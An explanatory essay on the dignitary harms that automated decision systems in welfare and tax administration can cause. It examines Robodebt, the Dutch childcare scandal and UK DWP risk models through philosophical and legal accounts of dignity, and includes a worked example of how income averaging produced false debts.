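# Dignitary Harms from Efficient Automated Decision Systems in Public Administration

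## How governments automate decisions about people

Governments use software to decide who receives a benefit, who owes money and who comes under investigation. An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely settles, an official decision about a person. Australian law has allowed computer programs to make social security decisions since 2001. The Attorney-General's Department counted 46 pieces of federal legislation that authorise automated decisions in *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024).

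Much of this automation is routine and useful. But some systems have met their targets for savings or volume while treating people as suspects. Dignitary harm is the wrong this does to a person's standing as someone owed respect, apart from any financial loss or distress.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, spread welfare recipients' annual earnings evenly over 26 fortnights (income averaging) and sent debt notices based on the result. The scheme was unlawful, and a royal commission condemned it in 2023. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly pursued thousands of parents for fraud and demanded large repayments, in some cases after software had scored their applications for risk. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

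### One claim from start to finish

A cleaner whose hours change from week to week claims a benefit that falls as earnings rise. This example is hypothetical, but governments use software at every step that follows.

A claim begins with an online form that has rules built into it, and in some schemes the form arrives already filled in. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes how this works for Dutch child benefit. When a municipality registers a birth, the record passes to the agency that pays the benefit, software prepares an application, and the parents only have to check it. In 2014 software settled 77% of these claims. Civil servants handled the rest, either because the system had flagged a possible fraud risk or because the case crossed a border and the database lacked the necessary information.

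Once the claim succeeds, software calculates the cleaner's payment each fortnight or month, and can also stop it. In August 2025 Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported on automatic decisions that had cancelled jobseekers' income support without any consideration of their circumstances. According to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation*, the system had not been updated to reflect a change in the law.

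Some months later, the benefit agency checks its record of the cleaner's earnings against the tax office's to find differences. Comparing two agencies' records on the same person in this way is called data matching. A difference proves little by itself, because the two agencies may count income over different periods or define it differently. Zouridis and colleagues found that Dutch agencies reuse each other's data even without a shared definition, as long as the data mean roughly the same thing. They also found that the receiving agency usually does not check the substance of the data.

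No agency can investigate every discrepancy, so it selects some cases for review. The Dutch tax administration uses software to settle about 90% of the 11 million returns it receives each year, and fraud-risk rules to select the rest for an official to handle.

When a benefits agency concludes that it has overpaid someone, it sends that person a debt notice. Software can calculate the sum and print the letter. Centrelink, the Australian agency that pays benefits, uses ADEX and MultiCal to calculate debts. *Automated States* (Bednarz and Zalnieriute, 2023) describes the print-outs as hard to understand and full of acronyms, because the designers had in mind the convenience of staff rather than that of the people who owe the money.

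The cleaner can object, usually first inside the agency and then before a tribunal or court. This may be the first time a person looks at the case. By then an error may have spread, because each step tends to treat the previous step's output as fact, and other agencies may have copied the result. Correction can be awkward even when everyone agrees that the decision was wrong. In the Dutch systems that Zouridis and colleagues describe, staff sometimes could not delete the data from a retracted decision and could only attach a note saying the data was inaccurate.

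### Rules, risk scores and advice

A rule-based system applies rules written by people rather than learned from data. The Attorney-General's Department gives the example of a payment for anyone over 18, where the software takes the applicant's age from identity documents and approves the payment if the applicant is old enough. Most of the Australian government's automated decision systems are of this relatively simple kind. Simple systems can still make mistakes, and if a programmer misreads the statute, the software repeats the error in every case it handles. Robodebt's averaging required no mathematics more advanced than division. Rule-based systems can also be hard to inspect. After years of additions to both of the Dutch systems above, even the IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the process.

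A risk score is a number, often from a model trained on past cases, that estimates how likely a claim is to be wrong or fraudulent. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses this method on advances, which are early payments to people waiting for their first instalment of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a machine-learning classifier assesses requests for risk before any money is paid. DWP made 1.4 million advances to new claimants in 2024-25, worth £0.8 billion, which helps explain why it wanted help choosing which requests to check. A model of this kind derives its criteria for risk from patterns in old cases instead of rules written by people, and even its programmers may be unable to explain a particular result.

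Officials use other tools only as advice. Employment services in several countries use software to predict which jobseekers are likely to stay unemployed for a long time. In Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia, the caseworker sees the prediction but still decides what happens next.

How much such a tool determines the outcome depends on what the official does with it. The Attorney-General's Department describes a range from software that fetches data for a person to analyse, to software that recommends a decision which an official signs without significant analysis. In the second case, the software's recommendation largely determines the decision. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, cite a study by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson which found that decisions improved in legal quality when software fully supported them. Most errors arose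 where the software's support was incomplete, because civil servants relied on it too heavily.

In October 2026, DWP told an MP that it does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). In November, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to identify claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. Both can be true because a review checks whether a claim is accurate and need not be a fraud investigation, but a claimant who receives a review letter may not feel the difference.

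Outsiders often cannot tell what type of system they are dealing with. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* recommended that agencies publish a list of the decisions they automate and name the type of system, even if it is a simple calculator.

### From the caseworker to the system designer

Officials used to have considerable discretion in how they treated a case. In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that this discretion made welfare workers, police officers and tax inspectors into policymakers, and he called them street-level bureaucrats. Bovens and Zouridis traced how computers changed that discretion in the Netherlands.

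Their main case is student grants. Officials in the old grants department knew many of the students and judged each one's ability and need. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They gave women less than men because they assumed women could sew their own clothes. The head of the department would see a student arrive by car and conclude that anyone with a car could pay for an education. This was a street-level bureaucracy, in which officials met citizens and decided their cases, and any computers were used to store records.

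Officials began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a new Student Finance Act in 1986, staff typed in the forms, the computer produced and printed the decision, and a person assessed the application only if the student formally objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy, in which staff still handle each case, but through a screen with fixed templates that leave them little to decide.

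Then students began to enter their own data and agencies linked their databases, and the typists' jobs disappeared too. The result is a system-level bureaucracy, in which software processes routine cases entirely without human involvement. The remaining staff design the systems, manage production, or deal with questions and complaints.

Dutch speeding fines went through a similar change in less time. Until 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a traffic sign had been missing. Under the new system, cameras record the number plate, computers issue a fixed fine, and a missing sign is no longer a reason to reduce it.

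Automated decisions still involve discretion, because somebody has to turn the words of a statute into conditions that software can test and choose a definition for every vague term. Bovens and Zouridis argue that the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts who do this have become the new policymakers. One of their choices can settle thousands of cases that they never see. It can also be legally wrong. A Dutch administrative court, for example, rejected the way the student finance system had translated the rules on travel expenses.

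Software can stop prejudiced officials from treating similar cases differently. But rigid software gives the same treatment to cases that differ, and Bovens and Zouridis consider this arbitrary too, because it ignores circumstances.

Their account probably overstates how complete the change has been. When Zouridis and colleagues returned to the subject in 2020, they cited research in which frontline staff still had some discretion, which the technology had merely concealed. Ministers and senior managers also still have to approve what the designers propose. But the later work adds another group with wide discretion, the data analysts, who search the records for patterns and suggest which cases deserve a closer look.

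### What agencies mean by efficiency

Agencies use "efficiency" to refer to several quantities, including the cost of handling a case and the number of cases that staff close in a given time. In work on fraud and error, they usually measure the money saved or recovered and the share of checks that find an error.

A programme can do well when judged by its savings but fall short when judged by how accurately it selects cases. In Britain's Targeted Case Review, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) checks Universal Credit claims that are at risk of being incorrect. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), the programme saved an estimated £581 million from 2022-23 to 2024-25, 11% more than DWP had expected. But only 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024-25 were incorrect, compared with an expected 24%.

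The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) overpaid an estimated £9.5 billion in 2024-25, and the government's auditors have qualified their opinion on its accounts, excluding the state pension, for 37 years. The department is under pressure to reduce these losses and has committed to gross savings of £14.6 billion from its work on fraud, error and debt by the end of 2030-31.

Governments automate decisions partly to save money and partly to keep up with modern benefit law, which is complicated and changes often. A well-designed system applies the current rules to everyone at once, sometimes within seconds, even as staff turn over. Bednarz and Zalnieriute credit Centrelink's early automation with guarding against the worst errors while the agency was losing experienced staff. Automation can also reach people who would otherwise miss a payment. A Dutch family's child benefit rises automatically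 when another child is born, and the paying agency's computers notify a second agency, whose computers start preparing an application for a means-tested supplement.

Automation does not remove the need for people. Civil Service World's *HMRC 'must learn lessons' from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (2026) reported that Britain's public spending watchdog praised the tax department for seeking innovative solutions and said staffing issues had contributed to an error in the programme. In Denmark, *Automated, Administrative Decision-making and Good Administration* (Røhl, 2022) drew on interviews with 43 policy makers and practitioners, among other evidence, and found that automation tends to support good administration in some respects and undermine it in others. Unlike most of the damage, the benefits seldom came about by themselves.

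### False positives, proof and override

A false positive is a correct case that a check flags as wrong. By the figures above, about four in five of the claims DWP reviewed in 2024-25 were correct.

A better model lowers the proportion of checked people who are honest but seldom reduces it to zero, because wrong claims are usually a minority. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports that DWP found its advances model about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk, and puts the savings at £4.4 million. If one request in 20 were fraudulent, random checks would find one fraud in every 20 requests examined, and a model three times as good would find three. The other 17 people would be honest. DWP's own analysis, published in July 2025, showed that the model also referred too many people aged 45 and over and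 too many non-UK nationals, so these groups were more likely to have to find and supply extra evidence.

A request for evidence is more serious when the claimant has to disprove an accusation than when an official reads the answer and clears the claim. The burden of proof, the duty to show that a debt or fault exists, normally lies on the authority that alleges it. The cleaner can fairly expect to provide evidence of entitlement when applying, but the agency has to prove any debt it later alleges. A debt notice that stands unless the cleaner can produce payslips from years ago reverses the burden in practice, whatever the statute provides.

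An official who can see that an automated result is wrong needs the power to replace it with another decision, which is called override. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), advises officials who commission new laws to consider whether a tribunal can review the substituted decision. The power to override can also be very narrow. Caseworkers have little scope to change the category that Australia's classification tool assigns to a jobseeker. A health professional can reassess the person only in certain circumstances, such as special barriers to employment or a significant change in the person's situation.

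## What a dignitary harm is

An agency inflicts a dignitary harm when it collects a valid debt in a way that treats the debtor as dishonest. If it sends a debt notice to the wrong person by honest mistake, it may not inflict a dignitary harm at all.

A public authority causes dignitary harm when it reaches, explains or enforces a decision in a way that treats a person as having less than the standing everyone shares. People with that standing can give their own account, and can expect officials to take it seriously and to give reasons. Officials must also treat them as able to understand and follow rules, and so may not make demands they cannot meet. The treatment can be a dignitary harm even if the decision is correct and the person is not upset.

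Philosophers often use "harm" only for making someone worse off, and "wrong" for failing to treat someone as one should. Dignitary harm is mostly a wrong in this sense. The definition above combines several accounts rather than following any single philosopher or court. Those accounts overlap in most cases but differ in a few.

### Persons and objects

Most modern accounts start from Immanuel Kant. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant distinguished things that have a price and can be replaced from persons, who have dignity and are irreplaceable. His rule is to treat humanity, in yourself and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. The word "merely" means that a tax office may use a cleaner's earnings to compile statistics, so long as it also treats the cleaner as someone with purposes of their own. *The Concept of Dignity and Its Use in End-of-Life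 Debates* explains that Kant based dignity on the human capacity to reason, choose and act morally, and held that nobody can lose their dignity.

"Dignity" names both a standing that people keep whatever happens and the demand that others respect it. A dignitary harm violates the demand but leaves the standing intact. The psychologist Steven Pinker has complained that writers on dignity condemn slavery for taking it away and then insist that nothing can take it away, which seems to be a problem for the idea of a dignitary harm. In *Dignity, Rank, and Rights*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2009) answers with an analogy. A free man enslaved by mistake is still free in law, which is why his captors must release him.

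Germany turned a version of Kant's rule into law. The first article of its constitution, the Basic Law, guarantees human dignity, and the Federal Constitutional Court applies the object formula, which forbids the state to make a human being a mere object of its action. In its 1969 decision on the microcensus, an official household survey, the court said that the state may not forcibly register and catalogue people in their entire personality, as if taking stock of things (cited in Orwat, 2024, *Algorithmic Discrimination From the Perspective of Human Dignity*). A later refinement, the subject formula, forbids treatment that fundamentally calls into question a person's status as a subject with value for their own sake.

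In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the armed forces shoot down an aircraft if someone was about to use it as a weapon. The court held that killing innocent passengers as a means to save others treats them as mere objects. Dignity here is a limit that no gain elsewhere can override.

The formula would forbid too much if applied literally to a benefits office, because any agency that processes millions of claims handles people partly as objects. The legal scholar Wolfram Höfling, whom Orwat cites, suggests asking whether other arrangements make up for this and still secure the person's status as a subject. On this view, software may calculate the cleaner's debt if the cleaner has a real chance to answer.

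### Standing and rank

The philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished two kinds of respect. Appraisal respect is esteem for someone's merits or conduct, which people earn in different amounts. Recognition respect means giving proper weight in one's decisions to the fact that someone is a person. An official who thinks the cleaner has behaved badly can withhold esteem but still owes recognition. Darwall later tied recognition respect to people's authority to make claims on one another and hold one another to account. *Dignity as recognition respect*, an article about court cases over gravely ill infants, extends dignity to people who cannot reason for themselves. This matters for benefits and care because many claimants depend on a relative to deal with the agency.

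Waldron starts from law instead of morality. "Dignity" once meant high rank, as in the dignity of a bishop or a king, and Waldron argues that modern law has given everyone a high rank instead of abolishing rank. In one of his examples, officers in London in 1606 stopped the Countess of Rutland in her coach and arrested her over an alleged debt of £1,000. They held her for seven or eight days, until she paid. The court of Star Chamber ruled the arrest unlawful. Nobody could arrest a countess for debt, partly because of her dignity and partly because the law presumed she had enough land to cover what she owed. Commoners did not have this protection, but Waldron observes that the law now gives it to every debtor.

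Much of this rank consists in how law treats people. Law mostly relies on them to apply rules to their own conduct, without waiting for an official to force them. When a dispute arises, it gives them a hearing before a tribunal that must respond to their arguments. Waldron concedes that real legal systems often fall short of this, but thinks their procedures still commit them to it, and that critics can hold officials to that commitment.

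A legislature that grants a rank could presumably withdraw it. *Rank Among Equals*, an article on Waldron's theory, suggests that the theory would be stronger if it drew on the ideas of human worth behind anti-discrimination law. That seems right, and it brings Waldron closer to Kant than his legal starting point implies.

### Humiliation and fair procedure

Landesman (1997), reviewing Avishai Margalit's book *The Decent Society* (1996), explains that a society is decent when its institutions do not humiliate people. An institution humiliates someone when it gives them sound reason to consider their self-respect injured, whether or not they feel humiliated. Margalit describes several forms of humiliation: treating people as machines, beasts or subhumans, taking away their control over important parts of their lives, and rejecting the groups they identify with.

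Margalit applies this directly to welfare, arguing that charity humiliates the people it helps because it rests on pity and expects gratitude. A welfare state makes the same help an entitlement. Rude officials may still humiliate claimants, but Margalit thinks nothing in the system requires it. IWM's *Trust in the Decent Society* adds that distrust is itself humiliating, and that a society is less decent if it lacks basic respect for a person's word. Landesman finds Margalit's defence of equal respect weak but thinks the judgements about particular practices are good enough to stand without it. Steven Lukes, in *Humiliation and the Politics of Identity*, is more doubtful and finds four difficulties with grouping so many kinds of mistreatment under one concept.

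The American legal scholar Jerry Mashaw brought dignity into the question of what procedures an agency owes people. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, the US Supreme Court had judged procedures largely by how many errors they produce and how serious those errors are. According to Cass (1986), a review of Mashaw's book *Due Process in the Administrative State*, Mashaw thought accuracy mattered but was a proxy for a right to legal arrangements that preserve the conditions for moral agency and self-respect. Above all, under this right, nobody may use state power to subject one person to another's will.

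This theory supports automation in some respects. People avoid being subject to another person's will by consenting to a decision or by living under general, impersonal rules, and Mashaw expects a bureaucracy to be rational and efficient. The Dutch grants official who judged students' need by whether they arrived by car had the kind of personal power that a fixed rule removes.

Mashaw admitted that he had no formula for settling disputes. Claims to respect compete with other claims, and no rule sets how much each should count. Cass called his attempt to build a workable model the "least successful part" of the book. The German court does not weigh dignity against other goods at all. That position is easier to defend when lives are at stake than when an agency has failed to explain a $40 debt.

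### Five ways a decision can degrade

Despite their differences, these accounts support much the same complaints. When a public agency makes a decision about someone, it can degrade them by accusing them without individual grounds, refusing to hear their answer, giving no reasons, ignoring their circumstances, or demanding something they cannot do.

Agencies have to choose whom to check, and an agency that writes to the cleaner to confirm last March's earnings is not accusing anyone. But if it asserts that the cleaner has cheated because people with similar records often do, the accusation lacks individual grounds. Orwat points out that what engineers call a prediction about a person is an assignment to a category, and that the data behind the category often come from groups that do not include that person. *A human right to assisted dying* discusses the work of the health researcher Jonathan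 Mann, who listed reducing people to members of a group among the common violations of dignity. Waldron borrows a stricter principle from the legal philosopher David Luban, that officials fail to respect someone if, on a serious matter, they refuse even provisionally to treat that person's word as given in good faith. Because this trust is provisional, officials can still check what the person says.

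Waldron also distinguishes a condition that anyone might fall into, such as bankruptcy, from a status that permanently marks someone as a certain sort of person, such as a serf. Owing money to an agency is a condition, but an agency that treats benefit claimants as a naturally dishonest class comes close to giving them a permanent status like the serf's.

A person who faces an accusation needs a chance to answer it. Citron's *Technological Due Process* describes notice and an opportunity to speak as basic requirements of American due process. Waldron argues that people need this chance because applying a rule to a person is unlike deciding what to do about "a rabid animal or a dilapidated house". The person has a point of view, and the official has to attend to it. A button for uploading documents does not meet this requirement if nothing the cleaner uploads can change the result. Luban argues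 that some people also need a representative, because they are inarticulate or don't know the law and nobody will hear them without help. Whether the listener has to be human is a separate question.

The exchange also needs reasons, because without them the cleaner cannot tell whether anyone considered the answer. Binns (2017) argues that people who make decisions with automated systems owe those affected a justification of the outputs, and draws the principles for it from the democratic ideal of public reason. Roughly, this means giving reasons that people with different outlooks could accept. A full account of a calculation may not meet that standard. Centrelink's acronym-filled print-outs recorded how staff had reached a sum, but they were of little use to someone who wanted to know why the agency thought they owed it.

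The complaint that a decision ignored someone's circumstances is harder to define, because every general rule ignores some circumstances. In *Empathy as a Public Value*, Beck and Ranchordas (2024) describe the resulting paradox that administrative law should be the same for everyone and yet sometimes slightly different for everyone. One of their examples is an upper-middle-class man who is struggling with his mental health or the paperwork of a divorce, though few officials would think him vulnerable.

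Waldron's discussion of rules and standards helps show where software has trouble. "When there is fog, drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, and drivers must use judgement to follow it. A rule might instead require drivers to slow down by 15 mph whenever they can see less than 100 metres ahead, which a simple program could apply. Turning standards into rules makes decisions more predictable, which Mashaw would value. It becomes degrading when the agency refuses to consider a relevant fact that the rule does not cover.

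Some demands are impossible to meet. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller, whom Waldron quotes, held that judging people by unpublished or retrospective laws, or ordering them to do the impossible, conveys indifference to their "powers of self-determination". Asking the cleaner for payslips from an employer that closed years ago is a small example. Often the person who receives a demand cannot meet it, even though most people could. Beck and Ranchordás argue that governments designed digital services for users with average skills who need no help. Ranchordás had earlier observed, in *Empathy in the Digital Administrative State* (2022), that people often make mistakes on complicated government forms, and that automation is removing the human ability to forgive them.

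A single failing may be minor, and a good reply can correct it, but failings do more harm in combination. An accusation without individual grounds gives the cleaner nothing specific to rebut, and a demand for lost records then makes even a general denial useless.

### How it differs from neighbouring harms

Dignitary harm usually occurs alongside other harms. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) reports that agencies using fraud-detection algorithms have wrongly accused thousands of benefit recipients, and lists bankruptcy, job loss and psychological trauma among the consequences. A refund may repair the financial loss without withdrawing the accusation.

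In *Digital Dignity*, Kadioglu Kumtepe and Riley (2024) use the philosopher Pablo Gilabert's distinction between condition dignity, roughly basic well-being, and status dignity, a person's equal worth. A digital barrier that keeps someone from a benefit damages their condition dignity. Their example of damage to status dignity is a state that uses people's data without explicit consent to judge their eligibility. That example is probably too broad, since few benefit agencies could work if every check needed consent, but the distinction is useful because dignitary harm concerns status.

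An error is a mismatch between a decision and the facts or the law. A tribunal can listen carefully and still get the sum wrong. An official who tosses a coin to decide whether people owe a debt wrongs all of them, including those whose cases the official happens to decide correctly.

Discrimination depends on a comparison between people. Orwat explains that in German law some forms, such as racial discrimination, violate dignity directly. But an agency that presumes every claimant is lying degrades them even though it treats them all alike. To bring a discrimination case, people also need initial evidence that they did worse than others in a comparable position, which Orwat notes is hard to find when a system treats everyone individually. By contrast, the cleaner's own file may be enough to show that the agency never considered a reply.

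Loss of privacy also overlaps with dignitary harm. In 1983 the German court drew on dignity and the free development of personality to establish people's right to decide how their personal data is disclosed and used. But an agency could cause dignitary harm without violating privacy if it kept the cleaner's records secure and used only what the cleaner had supplied, but refused to read the cleaner's reply.

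Distress is a state of mind. It can be good evidence of degrading treatment, but a correct and courteous refusal can also leave someone in tears.

The policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan use the term "administrative burden" for the difficulty people have in dealing with the state. It includes the effort of learning about a programme and complying with its rules, as well as psychological effects such as stress and stigma. Stigma is the part of administrative burden closest to dignitary harm, but otherwise the two can vary independently. A 40-page form for a complicated grant may be a heavy burden without insulting anyone, while a one-line letter calling the cleaner a fraud is insulting even though it takes only a few seconds to read.

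*Bureaucratic Oppression* attributes officials' mistreatment of people to status differences, dealings between strangers, institutional pathologies and divergent incentives. Any of these could lead to a dignitary harm, but they are distinct from the harm itself, because an agency could have all four and still treat a particular claimant well.

### Four test cases

The following cases are invented, and the verdicts apply each account to facts that its author did not discuss.

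Suppose first that the cleaner really owes $900. The agency proves the debt, considers an objection and explains its decision, then sends weekly letters calling the cleaner a parasite. For Kant and Darwall this is plainly wrong, because someone who behaves badly may lose esteem but keeps their standing as a person. Waldron accepts that law coerces people and that punishment carries a stigma, but thinks people should be able to undergo both while "remaining upright and self-possessed", so the letters fail that test too. They also humiliate the cleaner in Margalit's sense. The German test is more demanding, and a court might find the letters unlawful without finding that they fundamentally call the cleaner's status into question. Mashaw's theory applies least directly because the procedure was fair, although the letters offend the self-respect that fair procedure is supposed to protect.

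Now suppose the cleaner owes nothing, and the agency claims a debt only because a clerk mistyped a figure. The agency sends a letter setting out the calculation and asking whether it is right. The cleaner calls, and the clerk apologises and cancels the debt that afternoon. This is not a dignitary harm under any of the six accounts. The Supreme Court's approach in *Mathews* would count a small error cost, and there seems to be nothing else to count. The verdict changes if the agency knows that many of its letters are wrong and sends them anyway, leaving the recipients to find the mistakes. A Kantian would then object that the agency is using people as unpaid checkers of its work, and apologising to those who call would not answer the objection.

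The accounts disagree about a case in which software secretly flags the cleaner's file for fraud on flimsy grounds, nobody ever looks at the flag, and the agency deletes it after a year.

- Margalit has trouble finding humiliation, since in *Decent equality and freedom* (1997) he ties it partly to what an act communicates and symbolises, and this one communicated nothing. But the cleaner would have sound reason to feel injured on learning of it.
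- Waldron's theory and Mashaw's mostly concern the exercise of power over people, and the agency has not yet exercised any. Both would object as soon as the flag affected a payment and the cleaner could not contest it.
- The German court has held that cataloguing people can violate dignity in itself. One flag is a long way from a record of someone's entire personality, so the right to control one's data is the more likely ground for a complaint.
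- For Kant and Darwall, much depends on the people who set up the flag. If they were content to brand claimants as suspects on flimsy grounds, they failed to give those claimants proper weight, whether or not anyone acted on the result.

The flag is probably a minor wrong that made nobody worse off, and the word "harm" fits this case less well than the others.

Finally, suppose the agency gives no reasons and refuses to hear an answer, and the cleaner shrugs and pays. Kant, Darwall and the German court would still find the treatment wrong, because a person's standing does not depend on how they feel about it. Margalit agrees, since a person can have a sound reason to feel injured without feeling injured. Waldron stresses that rights-holders decide whether to pursue their own grievances, so the cleaner may choose not to complain, but this does not excuse the agency. Consent matters most to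 Mashaw, who treats it as a way of avoiding subjection to another's will. Mashaw's objection would largely disappear if the cleaner had freely chosen a quick process with no hearing, but shrugging afterwards is not that kind of consent. Counting complaints is a poor way to measure dignitary harm, because some people shrug only because they have never known officials to behave any better.

### Whether the word adds anything

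In 2003 the bioethicist Ruth Macklin, writing about medicine, called dignity "a useless concept" that means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy. According to a chapter of the US President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Dignity and Bioethics*, she argued that the word is at worst a slogan that replaces argument and at best a restatement of some clearer principle, as when people use "a dignified death" to mean a patient's right to decide about treatment.

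Autonomy alone does not seem to explain every dignitary harm. In a reply reported by the bioethics news site BioEdge, the philosopher Linda Barclay points out that medical staff often treat patients as social inferiors, and that respecting someone's choices is not the same as treating them with dignity. The contemptuous debt letters are another example, since they leave all the cleaner's choices open. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* adds voluntary slavery and dire poverty, which would not in themselves violate dignity on an autonomy-only view. The article also warns that the strategy of replacing dignity with other concepts works equally well against rights, which Bentham and Marx wanted to do without.

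Other defenders try to make the concept more precise. Doris Schroeder separates several meanings that Macklin treats as one. Suzy Killmister defines dignity as the capacity to uphold one's own principles, which is clear but leaves out infants and others who lack that capacity.

Macklin's other substitute, respect for persons, is much harder to reject. Almost everything in the list of degrading features would still hold if this phrase replaced "dignity", and Darwall's account is already a theory of respect for persons. So Macklin may be right that the word is dispensable, but the idea is still needed because it explains what the duties to hear people, give reasons and avoid impossible demands have in common, and why an accurate result does not fulfil them.

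The vagueness of dignity is a more practical worry. In 1999 the Supreme Court of Canada made dignity central to its test for discrimination. In 2008 it gave this up, saying that dignity was abstract and subjective, and that the test had become an additional burden on equality claimants. Waldron thinks "pedantic academic articles" had swayed the court. But the burden is a serious objection, since claimants had to prove unequal treatment and also an injury to something that had no clear definition. A benefits tribunal would do better to ask whether the agency gave reasons or considered a reply, which it can usually find out, and to use dignity only to explain why those questions matter.

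### Whether software can insult anyone

An insult ordinarily expresses an attitude, and a program that subtracts one income figure from another has no attitude toward the cleaner. Few people would say that a vending machine had insulted them by rejecting a coin. If humiliation depends on what an act communicates, it may seem that automated decisions can be wrong or harsh but never degrading.

A debt notice, however, carries the agency's name and the force of law. Officials chose the wording and decided what the software could ignore and what would happen to replies. The message is theirs even if none of them has heard of the cleaner, so the institution is insulting the cleaner through the software. Similarly, a sign barring some people from a waiting room is still an insult to them after whoever put it up has gone home.

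Officials often mean no insult, and this affects how much blame they deserve. But an institution can treat people as machines without hating them. Fuller objected to impossible demands because they convey indifference, which is easy to build into a system even when nobody intends cruelty.

Automation can also remove some insults. Claimants who use a web form avoid the rude officials Margalit had in mind, and some may prefer that. If a programming fault sends the cleaner an offensive letter even though the designers took reasonable care to prevent it, the letter is an accident, at least until someone reports the fault and the agency leaves it in place.

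## Robodebt and the averaging of income

Robodebt was the Australian government's programme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits. It had four official names between July 2015 and November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. The government started with a manual version, introduced an online platform in 2016, and then replaced that platform twice. The fullest account comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes.

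### How officials checked earnings before 2015

Australian employers report to the tax office what they have paid each employee over the year. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had for years compared these reports with the earnings that benefit recipients declared. It treated a difference only as a reason to look more closely. According to the Commission's overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, picking those with the largest differences and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file and contacted the recipient to see whether there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. The department could raise a debt only after these checks.

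Even then, staff rarely averaged people's income, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) explains that when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other information suggesting that the result was reliable. If someone on a fixed salary confirms that they earned the same amount every fortnight, dividing their annual pay by 26 gives their correct fortnightly income. The Commission did not object to this kind of averaging.

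### The automated process

The department identified 866,857 possible overpayments for the first three financial years that Robodebt covered. At 20,000 a year, staff would have needed more than 43 years to review them. The department therefore took staff out of most of the process, which was also how it expected to save money.

The software compared the two sets of earnings and sent a letter to anyone whose figures differed. According to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, a Federal Court judgment on the scheme (Murphy, 2021), the letter stated that recipients had to confirm or update their income by a certain date. Otherwise, Centrelink would rely on the tax office's figures, and they might have to repay money.

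The software averaged the income of people who did not reply and people whose evidence the department considered insufficient. It also averaged the income of people who logged on and confirmed that the tax office's figure was correct. The figure was often correct as a total for the year, but nobody warned them that the department would then divide it evenly across the whole period their employer had listed, including any months when they had not worked.

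The software then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight using the averaged figure. If the recipient had received more than the recalculated amount, the department treated the difference as a debt and could add a 10% penalty, which it called a recovery fee. People still on benefits had 28 days to agree to a repayment plan before the department began withholding part of their payments. Private debt collectors contacted former recipients who did not respond. The department could also order money to be taken from tax refunds and bank accounts, and Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* shows that the department generated the vast majority of these orders automatically. Some people were threatened with an order forbidding them to leave the country.

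Robodebt was a rule-based system. Some of its rules were meant to allow for people's varied circumstances, but it did not adjust its rules in response to its results. Even if a thousand people disproved their debts with payslips, the software would treat the next person the same way.

### A worked example

This example uses invented rates that are simpler than the real ones. The full benefit is A$550 a fortnight. A recipient can earn A$100 a fortnight before the benefit falls, and each further dollar reduces it by 60 cents. For fortnightly earnings of *y* above A$100, the benefit is therefore 550 − 0.6 × (*y* − 100), or zero if that is negative.

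A cleaner earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and earns nothing for the next 13. The cleaner claims no benefit while working, claims A$550 a fortnight afterwards, and reports everything accurately. The employer reports earnings of A$26,000 for the financial year, and averaging turns this into A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
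|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | A$0 | A$550 |
| Benefit paid | A$0 | A$550 |
| Earnings assumed by averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on assumed earnings | A$10 | A$10 |
| Alleged overpayment | none | A$540 |

Earnings of A$1,000 reduce the benefit by 60% of A$900, or A$540, leaving A$10. The cleaner received A$550 in each of the 13 fortnights out of work, so the department alleges an overpayment of 13 × A$540, or A$7,020. A 10% penalty would bring the demand to A$7,722, although the cleaner owes nothing.

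Averaging creates the false debt by moving earnings from fortnights when they could not reduce the benefit any further into fortnights when they could. Under these rates, the benefit reaches zero at earnings of about A$1,017, so nearly half of each A$2,000 pay packet had no benefit left to reduce. Averaging moves A$1,000 of each packet into a fortnight when the cleaner had no income.

Not every irregular worker would have this problem. If someone's earnings alternated between A$300 and A$900, the correct reductions would be A$120 and A$480, a total of A$600. Averaging the earnings to A$600 would produce two reductions of A$300, the same total. Averaging gives the worst results for people who had a reasonably paid job for part of the year and needed a benefit for the rest, which is a common reason for claiming one.

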